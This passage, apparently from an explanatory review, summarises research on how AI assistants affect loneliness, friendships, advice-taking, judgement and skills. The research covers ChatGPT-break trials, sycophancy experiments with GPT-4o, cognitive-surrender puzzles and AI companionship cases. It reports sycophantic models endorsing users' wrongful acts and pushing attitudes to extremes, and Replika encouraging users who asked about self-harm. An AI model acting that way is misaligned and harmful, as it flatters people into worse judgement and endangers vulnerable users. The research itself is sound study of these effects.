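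Zhao and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the fall in loneliness might have come through changes in people's social lives. Time spent socializing one week into the break accounted for 0.025 standard deviations, and satisfaction with social interactions for 0.054. These figures come from separate analyses and probably overlap, so they can't be added together. The order of events is clearer than in the Character.AI study, because the researchers randomly assigned people to give up AI and measured their social lives before the final loneliness score. But how much people then enjoyed their friends' company was not randomized, and those whose loneliness was already lifting by the end of the first week might have enjoyed it more for that reason.

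Satisfaction with time spent together seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of hours, so the trial bears on the worry that assistants make people enjoy one another less. Flattery is unlikely to explain the extra contact, because in the trial by Ibrahim and her colleagues, people spent the same amount of time with others whether they used a flattering model or a neutral one.

### Old accounts and heavy use

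How much people used ChatGPT each day made essentially no difference to the effect of stopping on loneliness (0.002). If assistants displace human contact by taking up time, people who use ChatGPT for an hour a day should gain more from stopping than those who use it for 15 minutes. However, people reported their own use, and errors in those reports could hide a modest link.

How long people had used ChatGPT did matter. Each additional standard deviation of account age went with a reduction in loneliness about 0.11 larger. By that estimate, people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer than average got no benefit at all:

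−0.10 + 0.11 ≈ 0.01

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. A man who has asked ChatGPT about everything since 2022 may have stopped asking his colleagues, even if each question takes only a few seconds. This fits the lost-requests argument better than the one about time. However, the researchers could randomize only who took the break, not when people had signed up. Early users may differ from later ones in age, job or temperament, and any of these might affect how they respond to a break.

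### Dropout and money

Before the final survey, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out. The one-day break was supposed to keep the dropout rates similar, but people who had already finished their break and earned their $5.71 had less reason to continue. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose loneliness was improving, the two-week break would look better than it was.

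A rough calculation suggests how large this problem would have to be. Suppose that 14% of each group would have left anyway and that these people were alike. The remaining distortion comes from the extra 12% who left the one-day group. For their departure to produce the entire difference in loneliness, theirs must have fallen more than that of the people who stayed by:

0.10 × 85.9 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations

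That is a lot for people who had taken one day off from ChatGPT. Half as much would still be surprising, but it would reduce the effect to 0.05. Dropout probably did not create the whole result, but it could have inflated it.

The main analysis also departed from the researchers' preregistered plan. They had intended to compare the final survey with the first, but instead used all five surveys, which gives a more precise estimate than comparing two. When they returned to a version of the original method and adjusted for dropout, the results were similar in size and direction. That makes it unlikely that they changed methods to rescue a failed result.

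Dolan notes that the researchers chose the size of the trial to detect a difference of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but it still had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the trial could have reached significance only by overestimating it. The researchers had also registered separate predictions for loneliness and mood, and mood did not improve. Correcting for both tests would raise the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. A second trial of the same size might well find nothing significant, even if the effect is real.

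Participants knew how long their break from ChatGPT was, so those who went two weeks without it may have reported being more sociable because they expected to be, or because they wanted the break to have done some good. They also stood to earn $74 more each than people in the other group, which they could spend on seeing friends. But if people were just giving cheerful answers or enjoying the money, their mood and general well-being should have improved too. Neither clearly changed, which makes the social results more believable.

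One comparison, however, suggests that participants may have exaggerated how much the break changed them. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did (−0.43 standard deviations), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Both findings could be correct, since the records varied widely and left out other assistants. The researchers had no similar record of whom participants saw, so they relied on what participants reported.

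OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant, though the result doesn't particularly favor its product. The researchers had already decided to study ChatGPT, and the company had no role in the design or analysis.

### After the break

The lower loneliness two weeks after the trial is encouraging but hard to interpret. There is no good evidence that the benefit grew from −0.10 to −0.16, because the later figure comes from only 442 people and has a margin of error from about −0.03 to −0.30.

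If an assistant displaces human contact while people use it, we might expect the loneliness to return when the assistant does. One explanation for why it didn't is that contact leads to more contact. A woman who rings her mother for a recipe may promise to ring again to say how it turned out. People may also have kept using AI somewhat less, as they reported, or may still have wanted to believe that the break was worthwhile.

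At the same follow-up, the two-week group felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. These results are relevant to the worry that assistants weaken people's judgement, but they reflect how people felt, and the researchers did not test how well anyone made decisions.

### Giving up Facebook

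The design followed that of two much larger trials. Allcott and colleagues paid some users $150 to give up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and others $25 to give it up for only the first of those weeks. They recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds, and the main analyses included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. But well under 1% of the people invited took part, so these trials also have a problem with untypical participants.

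Giving up Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. On average across the two trials and three feelings, the change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed the results under the title *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025). The effect is clearly small for one person, but it could add up across Facebook's many users.

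The researchers found no effect on mood in the ChatGPT trial, but with 625 participants, they would usually have missed an improvement as small as the one from giving up Facebook. Giving up ChatGPT might therefore improve people's mood as much as giving up Facebook does, or not at all.

About a quarter of participants also let Allcott and colleagues track their phone use. People who gave up Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes a day on their phones overall. Those who gave up Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it, but spent all of that time on other apps instead. An earlier Facebook trial, which relied on people's own reports, found a larger shift to time offline.

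People without ChatGPT might likewise have spent the time on Google, in which case less screen time would explain little of the extra socializing. The absence of a larger effect among heavy users also suggests this. But nobody tracked total screen time on participants' phones or computers in the ChatGPT trial, and nearly a tenth of the written answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, so less screen time may still be part of the explanation.

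Trials of giving up social media have had mixed results, as Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the evidence in *Am I Happier Without You?*. But ordinary correlations are less reliable than trials. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

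A trial that did reduce screen time had larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 iPhone users to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online with a laptop. Half began immediately and the rest waited two weeks. In the first group, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

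During the block, people felt more socially connected and spent more time on offline activities, including socializing in person, exercising and being in nature. Well-being rose by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.09 among those still waiting. The difference of 0.31 points is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of scores. The paper's larger figure of 0.45 for the improvement in well-being comes from dividing the change by how much changes varied between people, so it isn't comparable with the results for ChatGPT or Facebook.

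Everyone received the same payment whether or not they kept the block in place, so money can't explain the results. The lack of a financial incentive may also be why only a quarter of those who agreed to the block kept to it. Expectations are a bigger problem here than in the ChatGPT trial. Participants knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being, 83% were keen to use their phones less, and the comparison group had no short block of its own. Castelo and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have reported feeling better because they thought they were supposed to.

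These participants gave up two and a half hours of phone time a day, whereas 15 minutes of ChatGPT was enough to qualify for the other trial. But even a much weaker effect of the same kind could account for some of the 0.10 fall in loneliness. To separate the effect of less screen time from the effect of being unable to ask ChatGPT for help, researchers could have one group give up ChatGPT and another give up an equally time-consuming app that doesn't replace asking a friend, such as a puzzle app.

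Even when people benefit from giving something up completely, cutting down may serve them better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones and others used them for an hour less each day. Both groups did better than people who carried on as usual, but four months later the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Zhao and colleagues do not recommend giving up assistants, and would rather see developers build ones that help people work together.

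### Putting things off

In a much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten frequent users in South Korea go without language models for four working days. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers had selected them partly for their dependence on AI. They wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, for a total of 200 entries.

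Asking people for help could be hard. One participant worried about being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. Some participants asked anyway, and two found people more helpful than AI. Another thought people would have had more discussions with one another if the study had lasted a year.

Others searched the web, accepted lower standards or waited. One stopped perfecting her English in messages to her professor and put tasks off until the study was over. If the American participants also put tasks off, that would help explain why their working hours did not change. It would also make a two-week break look better than a permanent one, because people can postpone paperwork for two weeks and spend the time with friends, but they eventually have to do the paperwork.

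The Korean study had no comparison group, and ten people are too few to show how common these reactions are. All ten said that language models had got in the way of developing their skills, and one described himself as a developer "who can't even catch a bug". Several felt that work they had done alone was more their own. But they had volunteered for a study of going without AI, so they may have been more worried about it than most people.

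Both studies also took assistants away from people whose friends and colleagues still had them. If a participant rang her mother for a recipe, her mother may have read her one from ChatGPT. Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects of giving up social media could differ if many people did it at once, and the same is true of assistants. If the mother had also given up her assistant, she might have started ringing her daughter with questions, but neither trial could measure such calls.

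## Experiments on advice, flattery and judgement

If most people ignored an assistant's advice on questions such as whether to confront a sister, the advice could do little harm or good to their judgement. The trial that took ChatGPT away from its users did not test their decisions, but other researchers have studied what people do with an assistant's advice and how well they manage afterwards without it.

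### Acting on the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had a representative sample of 2,302 people from the UK population talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants first chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed their chosen subject with versions of GPT-4o that differed in how far their instructions stressed safety, how concrete their advice was, and whether the model had access to the participant's earlier answers. The ninth group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants took a second survey two to three weeks later.

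By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported that they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because GPT-4o had offered them suggestions too, in about two of every five exchanges. Following an AI's advice can be as minor as a gardener trying a different compost, and few people would worry about his judgement.

The figures also depend on what people remember and how generously they interpret it. Someone who was already planning to see her doctor can truthfully report following advice to do so. Luettgau and colleagues find the rate surprising because earlier research found that people take advice from one another selectively and often distrust advice from machines. But the trial didn't have anyone talk to a friend or counsellor, so it can't show that people defer to an assistant more than to another person.

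The researchers were more concerned that people followed advice about equally often regardless of the stakes. Software rated each piece of advice by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how much time it would take. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes. They were least likely to follow advice about the most severe problems, but 62% still did.

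This could mean that people trust assistants too readily with serious matters, but the advice may also have been sensible, since a serious problem is a good reason to act. The researchers had a program check each of GPT-4o's replies and replace any that looked harmful. Only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and without the filter they would have reached 22 participants. Because nearly all the advice was safe, the high rate at which people followed it doesn't show whether they could have spotted bad advice.

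An experiment by Landes and colleagues, described in *Tailored to you* (2026), varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad, so they were at least reading the reasons. However, a bad argument is easier to notice than a good argument that leaves out relevant facts.

Personal details made advice slightly more persuasive. When GPT-4o had access to participants' answers, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in everyday use, because an assistant with two years of stored conversations has far more personal information to draw on. Their overall measure of sycophancy did not predict whether people followed advice. When they split the measure into parts, people whose conversations contained more flattery followed more of the advice,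 but the researchers had not planned that analysis or randomized flattery.

Following the advice did not leave people happier. Just after the 20-minute conversation, those who had discussed a problem had, as one might expect, slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby (−0.09 on a combined score). By the second survey the difference had shrunk to −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. In each group, between 6% and 8% of people had worsened enough to cross a screening threshold for depression or anxiety.

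People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Those who act on suggestions may have been ready to change something anyway.

General well-being is also an imprecise measure of advice. A tenant who learns how to get her deposit back has received good advice even if her anxiety score stays the same. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) evaluated the advice itself. Across two studies with 210 participants, experts compared answers from language models with the top-voted answers on Reddit, and ranked the models' answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Advice from strangers on Reddit is a lower standard than advice from a friend who knows the family, but it is a fair comparison for someone who would otherwise have posted the question online.

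### Being told you were right

One Reddit user asked whether it had been acceptable to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that "your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins (The Decoder reproduces both replies).

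Cheng and colleagues compared 11 language models with people. They collected general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and the community votes. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

The researchers report that, overall, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since the results for the three sets of questions were 48, 51 and 47. If so, models affirmed users' actions about 87% of the time for general advice, compared with 39% for humans.

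Two of the researchers' choices make the models look more indulgent than they might otherwise. They picked Reddit disputes in which the community had condemned the poster, so the human endorsement rate was necessarily 0%. They also counted only replies that clearly took a side. For the harmful acts, a typical model took a side in about 1,430 of 6,560 replies and endorsed the act in 47% of those, or roughly one in ten of all its replies. The people in the comparison were also strangers voting on a website, who lose nothing by telling someone she behaved badly.

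Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how the affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how participants who were affirmed differed from those who were criticised, on scales from 1 to 7.

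| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict could mean apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

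The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to how people use assistants. Calculated from the reported percentages, willingness to repair a real conflict was about 4.9 after criticism and 4.4 after affirmation, so participants who received affirmation were still, on average, more willing than not to repair it.

The friendliness of the reply made no difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less and thought it worse when it was labelled as written by AI, but it influenced them just as much as the same words labelled as written by a human. Warning users that they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

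Participants rated the flattering model's replies as better and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it with a similar question was 13% higher. Many described it as objective or fair, even when it had only repeated their own account. This mistake is worrying because someone who knows that her best friend always takes her side can allow for it, but she won't do the same for a source she considers neutral.

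It is less clear that flattery made people's judgement worse. The trials compared affirmation with criticism, without a third group that received a neutral reply or no reply. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as agreement. The groups could therefore have differed because affirmation made people more set in their views, because criticism made them less so, or both.

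In the imagined disputes, participants' judgements could be compared with the community's verdict that the person was in the wrong. There was no such verdict for the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues explain in an earlier version of their paper that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, in which people's views might shift. Some participants had presumably behaved well and then spent eight rounds being told that they hadn't. If a woman lent her sister money, asked for it back and got shouted at, a model that persuades her to apologise has not improved her judgement. The live experiment shows that an assistant can shift people's view of a quarrel by about one point on a seven-point scale in a few minutes, which would be a reason for concern whichever way their view moved.

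Flattery also seems to affect opinions about public matters. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes experiments in which Rathje and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots and had them discuss topics such as gun control. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident.

### When friends take more effort

Friends can correct some of what a flattering assistant gets wrong, provided that people still talk to them and listen. In five studies with 3,075 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether flattery also affects how much people talk and listen to their friends. The team, which included Cheng, compared sycophancy with neutrality, avoiding the main weakness of her earlier experiments.

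All the versions ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format. The researchers told the sycophantic version to agree with users and support their views. They gave the neutral version no instructions about taking sides, then used a second pass to remove any remaining praise or agreement from its replies, because GPT-4o tends to agree by default. The challenging version began like the neutral one, but with a hidden earlier exchange in which the user had asked the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

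If a man wanted to stop speaking to an old friend who had missed his birthday, the sycophantic version might tell him that his hurt was understandable and that he deserved better friends. The neutral version might describe how he and his friend could each see the situation. The challenging version might ask whether he had ever missed a friend's birthday himself.

In the first three studies, which were short, people asked to describe a personal problem wanted much more understanding and reassurance from someone close to them than from an AI system, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations. They wanted practical information about equally from both. Other people, who discussed their problems with an assistant, felt that the sycophantic version gave them more understanding (0.54) and reassurance (0.73) than the neutral version did, though its information was no better. Flattery thus made the assistant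 more like a friend in the two ways that people had said they preferred friends.

In the third study, 592 people talked to one of these two versions and then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, relative or partner they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Neither effect is large. For the first, if one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had used the sycophantic version would expect to need more effort about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the version made no difference.

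These were predictions about conversations that never took place. Such predictions are often wrong, as the Chicago commuters' were about their fellow passengers. But an expectation can be enough to stop someone from picking up the phone, and feeling that the subject is closed can stop them even more easily.

The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who had an assistant talked to it 12 times, about problems they chose from a list of 16. The researchers had picked situations in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone, ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases, so the study is better evidence of what flattery can do than of its average effect on people who mostly ask about everyday matters such as recipes.

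Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. That gap of 0.20 standard deviations is equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower. Both groups were fairly content, and they spent practically the same amount of time with other people (a difference of −0.03).

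Everyone was more inclined to take a personal problem to close friends and family than to the assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on the seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic version. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the experiment.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that participants became less satisfied because other people compared poorly with the flattering assistant. Participants who used the neutral version felt better understood by people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, the margin was only 0.13. It shrank mainly because participants felt better understood by the sycophantic assistant, since they did not feel significantly less understood by people than the neutral group did. This margin statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. As with the mediation analyses of Character.AI users,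 the researchers had not randomized how well anyone felt understood, so this result does not establish causation.

This is the best evidence so far for the worry that assistants make friendship seem like hard work. But a gap between two assistants doesn't show which of them changed people's satisfaction. The neutral version may have raised it slightly, for instance by suggesting why a friend might have forgotten a birthday, while the sycophantic one may have had no effect.

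The study included a group without an assistant, which could have helped to settle this. But that group completed only the first and last surveys, so it didn't answer the weekly questions about satisfaction, time with others and whom people would turn to for advice. The main article reports no comparison between this group and the others, even on the questions everyone answered at the start and end. The study therefore doesn't establish that people would have been better off with no assistant than with a flattering one.

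Flattery had no clear effect on several outcomes that the researchers expected it to worsen. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group was no less humble about its own opinions (0.01) and did not rate itself significantly higher than the average person. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

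That last result is hard to reconcile with the findings on the Reddit disputes. The two teams measured slightly different things, since someone can see her sister's point of view and still refuse to apologise. The difference in comparison groups may matter more. Flattery had a clear effect on how people judged a conflict when researchers compared it with criticism, but they detected no effect on blame when they compared it with neutrality. Some of the apparent harm from flattery may have been the benefit, or at least the influence, of criticism.

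If so, an assistant that merely stops flattering people won't do for them what a frank friend does. It would also have to disagree with them, and many people would rather it didn't. In the fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the rest to think that its advice was the most useful.

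Each conversation lasted only three turns, and Kirk's trial found that the appeal of a warm chatbot faded over a month. In the three-week study, however, people felt slightly better understood over time, and more so with the sycophantic version, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. The effects were not limited to lonely people, as the size of people's social networks and their earlier trust in AI advice made no clear difference to the main results.

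GPT-4o is two years old, and developers have since worked to reduce flattery, as Anthropic did with Claude. The sycophantic version was also designed to exaggerate a tendency the model already had. The experiments are most informative about a risk that returns whenever a company trains an assistant to win approval or lets users choose the personality they like best.

### Right answers and wrong ones

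Judgement is easier to study with puzzles than with quarrels, because people disagree about the right answer to a quarrel. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, to which people often give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 by itself.

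Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, but didn't know that the researchers had programmed it to give some right answers and some confident wrong ones (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People working alone answered about 46% of the questions correctly. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

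Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. That must mean 80% of the times they consulted it, because nobody who accepted four in five wrong answers could score 31% overall. Participants rejected more of the wrong answers if they enjoyed thinking hard or were good at solving unfamiliar problems, and fewer if they trusted technology more.

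The same figures can serve as an argument for relying on an assistant. A right answer raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 15, so a chatbot that is right a fraction p of the time leaves people no better or worse off when:

25 × p = 15 × (1 − p), which gives p = 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5%

Any assistant that is right more often than that would improve people's answers on average, if they kept treating it the same way. Current models do far better on puzzles of this kind. Surrendering to them is a good policy for a puzzle about the price of a ball, as it is for finding the square root of 7,000. It is a worse policy for advice about a quarrel, because the assistant has heard only one side and no one can look up the answer afterwards.

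Good judgement also includes recognising what one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from being accurate. A friend asked about a rash may well say she doesn't know what it is, which can lead the person to see a doctor.

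### After the assistant has gone

Critics also fear that people who use an assistant lose the ability to manage without one. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had already been given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so skipping was a rough measure of giving up. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

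| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result exaggerates the harm because the exclusion rule kept more of the weakest participants in the AI group than in the other. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with GPT-5, who could copy the answers even if they couldn't add fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without help. The gap fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

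A six-point difference on three problems is equivalent to about one person in five or six solving one fewer problem. The results varied with how people used GPT-5. The 61% who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the problems when later working alone. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had it (77%).

People chose how to use GPT-5, so this result could reflect differences between them. The 37 people who had the assistant but reported ignoring it solved 89%, well above the group that never had one. The assistant can hardly have made them better at fractions if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the short test had found no significant differences between the groups.

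The random assignment still allows a rough estimate. If GPT-5 affected only those who asked it for answers, they must account for the whole six-point gap:

6 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 10 percentage points

That is a noticeable loss after 15 minutes, but it may be a loss of practice more than of ability. By the final problems, the people working alone had just done 11 similar ones, while those who copied answers had not. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that, at a minimum, the assistant replaced practice.

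They also propose two reasons why people might stop trying. Once an assistant has answered in seconds, working something out for two minutes may feel slow. People who never struggle with a problem also don't discover that they could have solved it. Either reason could apply to the woman who asks ChatGPT how to answer her brother. Frustration at losing the sidebar could also explain some of the skipping, although in the second and third experiments the comparison group also lost a sidebar, which had worked examples or test-taking tips. The researchers tested people immediately, so they can't tell whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

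Researchers have run longer studies on schoolwork. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor students rather than just give them answers partly prevented this harm. In a trial by Barcaui, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse afterwards. Together with the results for hints, these trials suggest that how an assistant helps matters at least as much as whether someone has one.

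Even experienced people may lose skills when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after they began working with AI support. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the clinics over those months may explain the drop, and the report describes research on the subject as nascent.

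### Decisions about one's own life

These experiments on skill used tasks that have right answers and can be practised, such as solving fractions and finding tumours. They did not test whether people became worse at choosing a job or answering a hurt friend, which is much harder to measure. Someone could lose the habit of doing arithmetic without becoming a worse judge of character.

For some personal decisions, the main problem is that people decide badly on their own. Researchers at Stanford asked people to write requests for financial advice, gave these to an AI model, and simulated what would happen to users who followed its answers. Stanford GSB reports that most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000 saved. The advice also covered things they had not thought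 to ask about. For example, 83% of the answers mentioned keeping some money within easy reach, compared with only 6% of the requests.

The simulated users followed the advice for decades, which real people seldom do. Luettgau's participants reported on a period of two or three weeks. Still, someone who follows even part of such advice could end up much better off. Practice would not help much here, because a person saves for retirement only once.

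Choosing a career is closer to what critics have in mind, since the answer depends on what the person wants. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues, run first with students and then with a larger national sample recruited online. Participants spent several days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans.

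The journal is a good comparison because both groups spent the time thinking about the same questions. Whether the result is bad news depends on the students' plans. A student who was going to study law only because her father had may be wiser for having doubts, but one who had wanted to be a nurse since she was twelve may have lost commitment she will need in her first year on the wards. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between these cases, and researchers would have to follow the students for years to find out which of them had chosen well.

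## Individual cases, and what companies and governments did about them

Researchers can't tell those two students apart from a questionnaire, but they could by interviewing them and asking each what had changed her mind. Individual cases can show that something happens, and often how, because people can describe what else they tried and whom else they could have asked. Cases can't show how often it happens, since journalists, lawyers and researchers look for striking stories. They also seldom establish the cause, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the assistant.

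### People with few alternatives

Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in a romantic relationship with Claude, which she calls Teddy. Her husband works a lot, her friends and family live in another country, and she has an autoimmune disorder. She described her options as "either talking to myself or the dogs, or talking to the chatbot" (Tait, 2026, *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*).

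Vera gradually moved from practical to personal use of the chatbot, as some critics expect people to, but she said it replaced nobody. She had struggled to find new friends since moving, and the chatbot may have made her less inclined to keep looking, though an interview can't establish that.

Rob, a software engineer, was caring for two ill relatives when he began a relationship with an AI character called Lani. He had a family and a support system but felt they were failing him. He told Tait he would "absolutely" have gone if a good friend had offered to discuss his troubles over lunch. Tait also questioned the two chatbots, and both replied that they had raised their partners' self-esteem. These replies are poor evidence, because a chatbot playing a devoted partner will give such answers whether or not they are true.

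Some people in the Elon survey described similar circumstances. One had no friends and used AI as a substitute, but would have preferred friends. An autistic respondent, quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses AI to "translate conversations and plan my responses", which helps them take part in conversations with people.

The same product can help some users and endanger others. Scientific American describes a study of posts by Replika users, many of whom felt less alone or found support for a mental health condition. Several considered it better than their real friends because it listened without judging. But Replika also gave encouraging replies to people who asked whether they should harm themselves. The company behind Replika later wrote that it had trained its models to respond more safely.

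### People who asked others for less

One respondent in the Elon survey called AI "an excuse not to go to the library" and a way to avoid asking other people questions. The respondent welcomed this displacement, though the people they used to ask might not. The respondent felt more capable and more independent, and thought AI was better than asking someone for an opinion, even though it got a lot of things wrong.

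Another respondent told AI how depressed they were while putting on "a fake smile" so friends and family wouldn't worry. The respondent might have hidden the depression anyway, but an assistant can make hiding it more bearable, which makes the family even less likely to notice.

More severe accounts come from people who think they are addicted. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study by Karen Shen and her colleagues, who suspect that the problem arises partly because chatbots grant almost any request instantly. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that the most common pattern was escapist role play, in which some users came to prefer a fictional world to their own lives. Others said that the chatbot crowded out other activities, or that they became distressed when they couldn't use it. Deleting the app had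 mixed results, while taking up another hobby helped some users.

### When the company changes the product

In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped engaging in erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. The change also applied to adult subscribers in other countries, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

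Julian De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

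Those percentages describe posts, and most users never post. People upset about an update have a reason to post that month, so the share of negative posts could triple without the typical user feeling much worse. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit attracts especially heavy users and that detecting words in posts is no substitute for a clinical assessment.

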